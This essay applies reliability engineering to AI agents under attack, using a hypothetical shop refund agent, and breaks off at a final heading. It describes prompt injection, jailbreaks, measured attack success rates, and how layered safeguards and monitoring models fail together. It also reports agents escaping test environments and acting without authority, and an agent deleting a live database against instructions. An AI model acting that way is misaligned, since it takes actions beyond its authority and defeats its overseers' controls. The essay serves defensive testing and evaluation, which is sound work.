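# Testing Whether Deployed AI Models Are Reliable Under Attack

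## What reliability and attack mean for an AI system

Aviation, nuclear power and car-making all depend on reliability engineering, which estimates the probability that a system will perform a required function, under stated conditions, for a stated period. This probability is the system's reliability. It means very little without the conditions and the period, because a "99% reliable" pump could be one that survives an hour in clean water or one that survives ten years in the sea.

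In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) keep this definition for AI. They require anyone who claims that a system is reliable to define what counts as a failure, specify the operating conditions (the users, inputs, tools, permissions and attackers that the claim covers) and document the evidence.

An online shop might use a customer-service agent, a program that takes its own actions toward a goal someone else has set. The agent reads customers' tickets, looks up their orders, answers their questions and can refund up to $200 without asking anybody. A large language model does the reading and writing, but it is only one part of the system. A retrieval system gives the model the relevant page of the refund policy. A memory holds notes on each customer's earlier tickets. Tools let the agent query the order database and pay out money. Filters scan inputs and outputs,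 a permission check holds back any refund above the limit, and a few employees approve the held refunds and keep the policy pages current.

The shop cares about the reliability of the whole system, which can be poor even when every part looks fine. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant whose retrieval system fetches a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, though no single component has obviously broken. In a real customer service case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had given out inaccurate information about bereavement fares without any attacker involved.

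### Capability is a different quantity

Developers usually report capability, meaning how well a system performs on average, as accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Suppose that two agents each get 90 out of 100 test tickets right. One always fails on the same ten, all of which involve foreign currency. The other fails about one time in ten on any ticket. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such agents. But the shop can work around the first agent's failures by sending foreign-currency tickets to an employee, and it has no comparable remedy for the second's. A badly formatted reply and a deleted database also each count as one failure in an accuracy score. The second has happened in practice, when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite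 instructions forbidding it.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton scored 15 models on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied agents on a benchmark where accuracy no longer separates the best of them. It found that two agents with identical mean accuracy can still differ substantially in how consistent they are from run to run, although in its small sample the more accurate agents were also more consistent. Capability probably helps reliability but doesn't guarantee it, so a buyer who wants to know how reliable an agent is has to measure that separately.

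### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though everyday speech uses the three words more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

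At the shop, the fault might be an old policy page that somebody forgot to delete from the retrieval system. The page promises refunds within 60 days, but the current limit is 30. The fault can lie dormant for months, until a ticket arrives for which the old page is the best match. The retrieval system then passes the page to the model, and the error is the wrong number now in the agent's working state. If the agent goes on to pay a refund on day 45, it has failed. Many errors never lead to a failure, and this one wouldn't if the permission check also compared dates and stopped the payment.

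These definitions allow for the specification itself to be wrong, so an agent can fail while following its written policy exactly. They also need to be broadened somewhat to cover a system that takes actions. Pan and colleagues count unauthorized actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures even when the final result is right. By this standard, an agent fails if it pays the correct refund but opens another customer's records in the process.

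Faults inside the model are harder to locate than a stale policy page. Nobody can point to the line of code that makes a language model misread a sarcastic ticket. In most testing of AI systems, testers therefore observe failures and then guess at the faults that caused them.

### From a mix of tickets to a failure rate

To put a number on failures, one has to know what the system will meet. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in ordinary use. Say that 99% of the shop's tickets are routine and 1% are odd: partial returns, gift cards, orders split across two addresses. Say further that the agent fails on one routine ticket in 10,000 and on 4% of the odd ones. The probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on one request drawn from its operational profile, is then

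0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0005,

or one ticket in 2,000. The odd tickets account for about four-fifths of that, though hardly anybody sends them.

The failure rate expresses the same information as failures per unit of time. At 2,000 tickets a day, the agent fails about once a day. A rate needs a measure of exposure, but this doesn't have to be time. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls. Aviation uses flight hours, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

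The same numbers also give the agent's reliability in the strict sense, which here is its chance of getting through a whole day without a failure. If the agent handles 2,000 tickets a day and gets 99.95% of them right on average, that chance is (1 − 0.0005)^2000, or about 37%, assuming failures on different tickets are independent.

All of these figures depend on the mix of tickets as well as the model. If odd tickets rise from 1% of the total to 3% in the weeks after Christmas, the probability of failure on demand rises to about 0.0013, more than two and a half times the old figure, even though the software hasn't changed.

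### Failure on purpose

The shop example has not yet included an attacker. Avižienis and colleagues count intruders as part of a system's environment, along with its users, its administrators and the physical world. A breach is a failure that an attacker causes on purpose, and it follows the same chain of causes as other failures. The attacker supplies an external fault, such as a sentence typed into a ticket. That sentence can do damage only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one take effect. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits a breach, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or the shop's filters and permission check.

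An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses to make a model fail. Language models are vulnerable to a particular kind because applications typically combine the designer's instructions and a stranger's text in one prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies these attacks mainly by the attacker's position. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model produces what its developer has forbidden. In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in content that the model reads while doing its job, such as an email or a web page, and these instructions make the model act against its user's interests. NIST also calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

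The distinction is somewhat less clear for the refund agent, because the customer is both a user of the system and a stranger to the shop. A clear case of prompt injection would be an instruction hidden in a product review that the agent reads while helping someone else.

An attack has already succeeded against a system much like the refund agent. In 2026 OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it trained to generate attacks, against an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red worked on a simulated version first, then attacked the live machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the machine to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

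Testers summarise such trials by the attack success rate, the share of attack goals achieved. Because attackers can retry, a careful report also gives the number of attempts. A rate "within 10 attempts" means the attacker may try each goal up to 10 times. Both the setting and the number of attempts can greatly affect the rate. VentureBeat compared figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

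Later models do much better. For Anthropic's Opus 5, The Decoder reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% within 15 attempts on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. The route of the attack still matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red delivered directly through chat, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which reports the OpenAI figures, warns that they are shares of attempted attacks in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

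### One input in a million

Attacks should not be folded into the operational profile as one more kind of odd ticket. Suppose the agent improved until it failed on only one input in a million. At 2,000 tickets a day, ordinary customers would meet a bad input about once in 500 days, and most shops would be delighted with that.

Suppose an attacker finds such an input. The attacker sends that same ticket every time, from as many accounts as necessary, rather than drawing tickets from the operational profile. For those tickets, the probability of failure on demand is 1. A hundred of them at $200 each cost the shop $20,000 in an afternoon. The figure of one in a million remains correct for customers who mean no harm.

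Rarity still gives the shop some protection, because the attacker has to find the input first. That search takes effort, which is why testers can count an attacker's effort where reliability engineers count hours of operation. But attackers don't have to guess at random. They can start from what has worked on other systems, watch how the agent responds, and rehearse on a copy, as GPT-Red did. Only the first attacker has to do this work, since whoever finds the input can pass it on. The randomness of language models doesn't help the shop much either, because if an input works one time in five, the attacker needs about five tries. The refund agent is also exposed because anyone can open a ticket. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observes that agents that deal with the public are more exposed to untrusted inputs.

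An older result from the game of Go shows how wide the gap between average and worst-case performance can be. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how researchers at the research organisation FAR.AI trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, a Go program of superhuman strength. The adversary won 97% of its games, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers had picked Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since the whole point of the game is to withstand an opponent. The result undermines the hope that a system will become safe from attack merely by becoming very good at its job, though it doesn't provide a breach rate for a language model in 2026.

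### Who studies the problem

Reliability engineers tend to leave out attacks, as Rabanser and colleagues do, while adversarial machine learning researchers tend to leave out ordinary inaccuracy, as Vassilev and colleagues do. Government institutes have worked mostly on attacks, often with companies. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute took part in the competition that Zou, Lin and colleagues describe in *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*. Members of the public attempted 1.8 million prompt injections against 22 agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times.

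Experts do not seem to regard defence against such attacks as the most promising use of new money, although the evidence is thin. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 53 specialists, about a tenth of those invited, rated areas of reliability and security research on their importance and on how much progress $10 million would buy in two years. Of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank, oversight and monitoring of agents came 4th, defence against jailbreaks and prompt injections 51st, and adversarial robustness to perturbations 65th. Only about four people rated each of the two low-ranked areas. The survey also defined importance by harm on the scale of a hundred deaths or $10 billion in losses, which a refund agent is unlikely to cause.

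## Stating the claim to be tested

Suppose the company that built the refund agent tells the shop that the agent is "robust". It is hard to think of a test result that would prove this wrong. If a tester gets a $150 refund for goods that never existed, the company can answer that no real customer would go to so much trouble, or that the agent handled the other 2,000 tickets that day correctly. The shop needs a claim specific enough for a test to contradict, and needs it before testing starts, because afterwards everyone involved will be tempted to fit the claim to the results.

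### Failure, conditions and evidence

The definition of failure, the operating conditions and the evidence that Pan and colleagues require are all harder to write down than they sound.

A definition of failure has to cover difficult cases in advance, and perhaps the most difficult is an agent that declines to act. Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. That seems right for a single ticket, but an agent that handed over every ticket would then have a perfect record, so the shop should also limit how many it may hand over.

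Another easy mistake is to define failure by what the software does, when the shop cares about what happens to its money and its customers. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report on how developers can justify trust in software, distinguishes a specification, which describes the software's behaviour at its interface, from a requirement, which describes the effect wanted in the world. Its example is an Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, killing a pilot. The software kept reverse thrust disabled until the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which took nine seconds on a wet runway in heavy wind. The software met its specification but not the requirement that reverse thrust be disabled only in the air.

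A specification for the refund agent might be that it never pays more than $200 at a time without approval. An agent that sends one customer four payments of $150 meets this specification. But the requirement is that nobody receives money the shop doesn't owe them, and a tester should count any violation of that requirement as a failure.

More serious failures also need stricter limits. The National Research Council suggests that a railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, but a wrong "go" only once in 100 million hours, since the first causes a delay and the second may kill people. Similarly, if the refund agent wrongly refuses a refund, an employee can apologise and pay it the next day, but nobody can take back a home address that the agent has given to a stranger.

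The operating conditions for the refund agent might include tickets in English, no more than 3,000 tickets a day, and policy pages that an employee updates within a day of any change. The National Research Council treats people as components wherever a system depends on their behaviour, so the evidence includes how often employees update the pages on time.

The evidence has to come from the exact configuration that the shop will run. If the shop changes a prompt, a tool or the model, Pan and colleagues say it should retest whatever the change affects. The evidence also needs a measure of exposure. They illustrate this with a complete reliability case for self-driving cars on Californian public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The case defines failure as a disengagement, which is when a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo had the most disengagements of four companies, 224, but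 the fewest per mile, at 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was 0.593 per thousand miles. Comparing raw counts would therefore rank these two companies in the wrong order. The definition of failure also limits the case, because a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupted isn't a disengagement.

### Breaches as failures

Miles are a sensible measure of a car's exposure. The equivalent for a system under attack is much less obvious, and the classic discussion of the problem is more than thirty years old.

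In the 1980s the US Department of Defense used criteria known as the Orange Book to grade secure computer systems by the safeguards in their design and development. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected that a buyer could not infer from a higher grade that a system would suffer fewer breaches in use. Reliability engineers had long measured how often a program failed, rather than judging it only by how carefully it was built. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure security in a similar way, and proposed an analogy that gives each reliability concept a counterpart in security.

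A breach, defined as behaviour that deviates from the security requirements, including unwritten ones that anyone would reasonably expect, corresponds to a failure. A vulnerability corresponds to a fault, which can be pictured as a region of the input space where every input makes the system fail. The population of attackers and normal operation together correspond to the usage environment, because they determine which inputs arrive.

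They count bribing or blackmailing an employee as an attack on the system, even if the attacker never touches a computer. By that definition, the shop's system includes the people who approve large refunds, and a claim about the agent should state whether it covers attacks on them.

### Counting effort instead of time

The last pair in the analogy, time and effort, matters most for testing. Engineers count failures against time, miles or requests because these track the load on a system, but time doesn't track the load from attackers. If nobody attacks the refund agent in January, it will get through the month without a breach, however weak it is. A year without a breach might therefore mean that the safeguards are strong or that nobody attacked.

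Littlewood and colleagues therefore count the effort that attackers spend. This could be hours of work, but it can also include money, skill and preparation on another system, which the shop would never see. It even covers attacks that take almost no time, such as offering a bribe, where the chance of success depends on the size of the bribe.

The effort to breach, E, is the effort that goes into attacking the system before the next breach. The counterpart of the reliability function is then

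R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that attackers spend an amount e and still have not breached the system. A pump's reliability function gives the probability that it is still running after t hours, and this one can be read in the same way, with effort on the horizontal axis.

Suppose that attackers find a new way into the refund agent about once per 50 hours of work. In January nobody tries, so the expected number of breaches is zero. In February somebody recommends the shop on a fraud forum, and strangers spend a total of 100 hours attacking the agent. The agent is exactly as resistant as it was in January, but the shop should now expect about two breaches. If breaches occur at random, the chance of getting through February without one is e^−2, or about 14%.

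This is why Littlewood and colleagues separate breaches per unit of effort from effort per unit of time. A shop owner who wants to know the chance of a breach in the coming year needs both. The first is a property of the system, so testers can estimate it by attacking a copy. They can't estimate the second this way, because it depends on conditions outside the system, such as how many people have heard of the shop, what a refund is worth to them, and whether an easier target is available.

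The shop therefore can't combine accidental failures and breaches into a single rate unless it knows how much effort attackers will spend over time, which it rarely will. It needs one claim about ordinary customers, measured per ticket, and another about attackers, measured by the effort they spend.

### Doubts about the analogy

The 1993 paper is tentative, and much of it concerns the ways in which the analogy might break down.

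The calculation for February assumed a constant rate of one new way in every 50 hours. Littlewood and colleagues argue that the rate could fall, because a sensible attacker tries the most promising ideas first, or rise, because the attacker learns about the system from failed attempts. These effects might cancel and leave the rate roughly constant, but in 1993 nobody had the data to tell. R(e) may also never fall to zero, in which case some systems would withstand even unlimited effort.

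Adding up the hours of several attackers raises a related difficulty. For the refund agent, it is doubtful that a hundred people who try for an hour each are as dangerous as one person who tries for a hundred hours, as they would be if the success rate were constant and the attackers independent. The hundred may all paste in the same trick from the same forum, so that the shop has faced one short attack many times. The single attacker can use what they learned in the first ninety hours to improve later attempts.

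A more basic problem is that an operational profile assumes a stable distribution of inputs, but attackers change their inputs as they drop methods that fail and invent ones that neither they nor the owner had thought of at the start. Littlewood and colleagues partly answer this themselves by pointing out that ordinary use also produces inputs that nobody anticipated. To the owner, these can look much like the inputs from a new attack. The answer seems less convincing for an agent that reads free text, because the space of possible attacks is about as large as the language.

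Breaches are harder to count than failures. Some vulnerabilities allow many more breaches after the first with almost no extra effort, so the effort to breach has to refer to the first breach through each vulnerability. The owner may not notice every breach. A failed attack can still be worth something to the attacker, who might sell a list of what doesn't work.

Later research did not remove these doubts. Vilhelm Verendel's survey *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) covered 90 papers and found little solid evidence that their numbers reflected security in operation. Few of the methods had been seriously compared with what happened to real systems, and many relied on assumptions borrowed from other fields, including reliability. The survey predates language models, but a score for an AI agent is open to the same criticism until somebody compares it with the agent's record in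 use.

### Which claims a test can refute

Herley (2016) raises a separate, logical objection in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A breach shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because the breach may not have happened yet. A prediction that a system will be breached therefore cannot be refuted unless it includes a date. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute a person who insists that someone will guess it eventually.

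The same applies to advice of the form "without this filter, you are not secure". To refute it, someone would have to find a system that is secure without the filter, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley concludes that defenders have reasons to add safeguards but never to drop one, so useless measures accumulate.

The opposite claim, that a set of safeguards is sufficient, is easier to test because one successful attack refutes it. But the claim must specify which attacks count. Herley gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition that is too vague. Whenever an attack fails, someone can say the attacker wasn't motivated enough. The company selling the refund agent can also use the phrase to dismiss a successful tester as unrealistically determined.

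The best reply to these objections is to claim less. If the claim states how much effort the attacker spends, under what conditions, and how often the attacker may succeed, a trial can show it to be false. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems whose security requirements are modest, because only such systems suffer enough breaches for anyone to learn from, and because attempts to demonstrate extremely high reliability in software had been notably unsuccessful. They suggested having "tame" attackers try to breach a chosen system, and some of them were already running a pilot experiment of this kind. The refund agent suits this approach well, since a breach costs the shop a limited amount and testers can attack a copy thousands of times.

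Certification bodies already work with claims that depend on an attacker's effort. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, has several levels of vulnerability analysis. *Scheme note 11* (2013), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, points out that the standard describes the top two levels identically except for the attack potential that a product must resist. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains how to rate that potential for smartcards, based on the time an attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment.

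This shows that people can write and use such claims, but not that the ratings predict breaches, so a weaker form of Verendel's objection still holds. A trial can establish what hired testers achieve in eight hours. To check the further claim that real attackers would achieve no more in that time, the shop has to keep records of the real attacks it discovers.

### Specifying the attacker

A claim of this kind must state the attacker's properties. The usage policy is a good place to start. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers turn each prohibition on users into a requirement on safeguards, then state which attackers they are considering and what they assume. For example, "Customers may not obtain refunds by deception" becomes "The safeguards must prevent customers from obtaining refunds by deception", and the developer then has to describe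 those customers.

The description begins with the attacker's goal. For predictive models, NIST (2025) sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a service, making it produce wrong results, and extracting private information. An attacker could pursue the same goals at the shop by flooding the agent with tickets so that nobody else gets an answer, obtaining a refund that isn't due, or reading another customer's order history. A test of one is weak evidence about the others, since they involve different tools and safeguards.

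Access is what the attacker can observe and control. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three degrees of it:

- With full internals, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how a small change to the input would change any value inside the model.
- With output scores, the attacker can send any input and sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs.
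- With outputs only, the attacker sees just the finished text.

Customers of the shop have the third kind. But if the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, they can also study a copy with full access to its internals, though without the shop's prompts and filters. The claim should also list the places where the attacker can write, because someone who can post product reviews has a route into the agent that someone limited to tickets lacks.

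An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access. An attacker may see only the agent's replies and still know exactly how the safeguards work, perhaps from having worked at the shop. NIST uses "white-box" for attacks with full knowledge of the system, "black-box" for those with little or none, and "gray-box" for the range between. A black-box attacker more realistically represents a stranger, but testers also use white-box attackers to find out the worst an attacker could do. The shop has good reason to do the same, because details of safeguards leak, and the agent may tell a customer that refunds above $200 go to an employee.

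The budget is the most contentious item. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors within 24 hours is far weaker than good cryptography. This is surely the right standard for a developer whose model serves millions of people, since one attack may work everywhere. For the shop, a claim that includes a budget describes the risk better, because few people will bother to attack if a day on such a cluster costs more than they can take in refunds. This no longer holds if someone else pays for the search and publishes the result.

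A usable budget limits several resources, such as hours, tickets, accounts and money, because a limit on hours alone would let an attacker send a million automated tickets in an afternoon.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The shop still has to decide which failures to write claims about. Engineers have a standard procedure for this called failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a system could fail and, for each one, what would cause it, what would follow, how someone would notice it and what could prevent it. Pan and colleagues adapt the procedure to AI by looking for failures at four levels.

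At the component level, one part fails in a familiar way, such as the model misreading a ticket or the retrieval system returning an old page. At the level of the operating loop, individual outputs may look plausible, but the agent skips a check, relies on an outdated note in its memory or keeps retrying when it should stop. At the level of agent conduct, the agent does something it has no authority to do. At the level of network and governance, failures occur in how agents and people work together, for instance when a crucial fact is lost from a summary passed from one to another.

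The table applies this to the refund agent. The severity ratings are illustrative.

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Detection | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component: agent pays a refund on day 45 | Old policy page in the retrieval system | Loss of up to $200 per ticket | Low | Weekly comparison of refunds with order dates | Date check before payment |
| Operating loop: agent pays the same refund twice | Payment tool times out and the agent retries | Double payment, on many tickets if the tool is down for long | Medium | Matching of payments to order numbers | Payment tool accepts one refund per item |
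| Operating loop: agent trusts a false note that a return has arrived | Attacker's ticket text ends up in the agent's memory | Repeated refunds for goods the customer kept | High | Search for notes with no matching warehouse record | Agent confirms returns with the warehouse system |
| Agent conduct: agent discloses another customer's address | Instruction hidden in a product review | Loss of privacy that nobody can reverse | Very high | Log of records opened on each ticket | Database releases only the records of the customer on the ticket |
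| Agent conduct: agent splits a $600 refund into three payments | Customer talks the agent around the limit | Payment escapes human approval | Medium | Daily total per customer | Limit applies to the total |
| Network and governance: employee approves a fraudulent $900 refund | Agent's summary omits a warning in the order history | Loss above the agent's own limit | High | Second review of a sample of approvals | Employee sees the original records |

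A serious incident can belong to all four levels. Pan and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity evaluations in which agents escaped their test environments. An agent found an open network path, continued past the point where it should have stopped, and affected real systems without authority, and the incident exposed weak oversight of the evaluation. The middle two levels are the easiest to confuse. At the operating loop level, an analyst checks whether the agent followed its rules for checking and stopping, and at the agent conduct level, whether its actions stayed within its authority.

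The levels help with choosing safeguards. A better model might misread fewer tickets, but it would not help the employee who sees only a summary. For agent conduct, Pan and colleagues recommend describing the agent's job as carefully as for a junior operator, while restricting its permissions like those of an untrusted account. Several safeguards in the table follow this advice. For example, the database withholds other customers' records regardless of the agent's reasoning.

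Many versions of the analysis also score how often each failure occurs. The shop can estimate this for the payment tool, which has a history of timeouts, but it would have to invent a number for the hidden instruction, because the frequency depends on how many people try it. Effort to breach is a better entry for such rows. The analysis also treats rows one at a time, so it can miss a single cause that defeats several safeguards at once.

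Each entry under "safeguard" is also a claim, so the shop should apply Herley's remedy for claims that nobody can refute and state when the safeguard ought to make a visible difference. For example, testers could plant the same instructions in reviews and run the agent with and without the restriction on the database. If the agent discloses as many addresses either way, the restriction isn't working.

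### A testable version of "the agent is robust"

The shop can now replace the company's assurance with something it can test. The following claim covers a single goal, getting money that the shop doesn't owe:

> An attacker works alone for up to eight hours, using at most five customer accounts and 200 tickets. The attacker has read the refund policy and a full description of the safeguards, but sees only the agent's replies. The attacker has less than a 10% chance of obtaining any payment that the shop does not owe.

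The claim's operating conditions would specify the model version, prompts, tools, filters and $200 limit. They would also exclude bribed employees and stolen accounts, which need separate claims. For evidence, the shop could hire 60 testers, give each a separate copy of the system with invented orders, and have an employee compare every payment with the order records.

The shop should also decide in advance how to interpret the result. If the true probability were 10%, 11 or more of the 60 testers would succeed only about 3% of the time, so a result that high would be good grounds for rejecting the claim. One success or none would support the claim, because a result that low would occur less than 2% of the time if the probability were 10% or higher. Anything from 2 to 10 successes would be inconclusive, and the shop would have to hire more testers or make a weaker claim. These figures assume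 that the testers work independently and resemble the attackers in the claim.

Even if a claim of this kind is true, the shop still needs to work out the risk from repeated attacks. Suppose the real probability is 9% and 20 such attackers turn up in a year. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them gets a refund is about 85%. A shop with a firm cap on total refunds per day might reasonably accept that risk, but it shouldn't accept the same risk of exposing its customers' addresses.

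## Why several safeguards can fail together

The shop's claim covers the whole agent, but the company selling it will probably have a separate figure for each safeguard. Suppose a filter on incoming tickets misses 5% of attacks, and a second language model that reviews each payment before it goes out also misses 5%. The company may multiply the two and claim that only 0.25% of attacks get past both. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is often false, and the true figure can be several times higher.

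### Series and redundancy

Components are in series if the system needs all of them to work. The refund agent can't settle a ticket unless its retrieval system, model and payment tool all work, so if each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the agent works about 97% of the time. Components are redundant if the system needs only one of them. The filter and the reviewing model are redundant in this sense, because an attack succeeds only if both miss it. The chance of that is

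P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the filter missed).

Multiplying 5% by 5% is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning the reviewer is as good at catching attacks that got past the filter as it is at catching attacks in general.

Hardware engineers often have grounds for multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components to estimate how likely they are to fail together. As Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, engineers assume that hardware components share no design faults and fail mainly because each one degrades separately. Software fails when an input reaches a mistake in its design, not because it wears out, so two programs with similar mistakes will fail on the same input.

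Even hardware suffers common-cause failures, in which several components fail for one shared reason. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The standard correction is the beta factor, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes as the probability that a common cause disables the other components too. If a pump fails 1% of the time and a tenth of its failures also disable the backup, both are down at least 0.1% of the time, ten times the 0.01% expected if each failed independently 1% of the time. At the shop, the filter and the reviewer might both run on the same language model, so one bad update would weaken both at once.

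### When some attacks are harder than others

Two safeguards can also fail together even if they share no components. Eckhardt and Lee proved this for N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. They define θ(x) as the proportion of programmers, out of everyone who might have written the program, whose version fails on input x. For safeguards, θ(x) is the chance that a safeguard picked at random from all those that developers might have built misses attack x.

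For any single attack x, two separately developed safeguards miss independently, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the attacks that arrive gives

P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the company's product. The variance measures how much attacks differ in how hard they are to catch. Unless all attacks are equally hard to catch, the variance is positive and the product is too low.

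Suppose that nine attacks in ten are easy to catch and the tenth is hard:

| Attacks | Share of attacks | One safeguard misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 16.81% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.69% |

Each safeguard misses 5% of attacks, as the company said, but about 1.7% get past both, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if the safeguards failed independently. An attack that gets past the filter has an 82% chance of being a hard one, so the reviewer misses about 34% of the attacks that reach it. A third safeguard of the same kind would lower the combined miss rate to about 0.7%, compared with 0.0125% if all three failed independently.

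These figures hold for a fixed mix of attacks. An attacker who works out which attacks are hard will send only those, and about 17% (0.41²) will get past both safeguards. The misses are independent in this case because every attack has the same θ, but the joint miss rate is still high because each safeguard misses 41% of the attacks.

The formula also assumes that both safeguards have the same probability of missing any given attack. If their miss probabilities differ, say θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), the probability that both miss is the product of the two means plus the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂. The covariance can be zero, or negative if the attacks that are hard for one safeguard are easy for the other. The shop should therefore look for a second safeguard that is good at catching what the first one misses, even if its average catch rate is unimpressive.

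### Programs written separately

The classic evidence comes from an experiment by Knight and Leveson. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. All 27 programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

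Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, when only about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

Using two universities didn't prevent this, since the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed all turned up at both. For instance, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. They suggest that some parts of any problem may be harder than others, which is the situation Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes. Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, with student programmers. They concluded that a redundant system may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently,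 but not that redundancy is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, working in three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 predicted. Many of them contained the same geometrical mistake, computing the wrong circle around three points. Changing the programming language did little to prevent this.

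Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this gain comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the original mean. The worst groups still failed 419 times.

People are most tempted to multiply safeguards' miss rates when the result is too small to check. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 100,000, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of one in ten billion, which no practical test could confirm. Butler and Finelli make this objection to redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, where they argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at extremely high reliability.

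### AI components that fail together

Teams that use one AI system to check another often run both on the same model with different prompts. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how much a shared model matters. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another over 18,000 tasks, and a fixed program scored both. When the two agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for one of them significantly weakened the association between their failures. Choosing a model from another vendor made no further reliable difference, and both agents still failed on 79% of the tasks on which either did.

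Shared blind spots probably explain only part of this. The second agent works from the first one's output, so a mistake by the first can also mislead the second. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes how one agent's wrong output can become an accepted premise for the next.

Yang's experiment avoids this problem because each safeguard judged the same material separately. Yang used 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Four language models judged them, as did a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for suspicious patterns. If two models that each missed 10.5% of the bad actions had erred independently, both would have missed the same 1.1% of those actions, but they both missed 5.2%. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and a model that missed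 10.5% both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Adding the rules to a model therefore left fewer bad actions undetected than adding a second model, even though the rules missed more on their own.

### What an adaptive attacker changes

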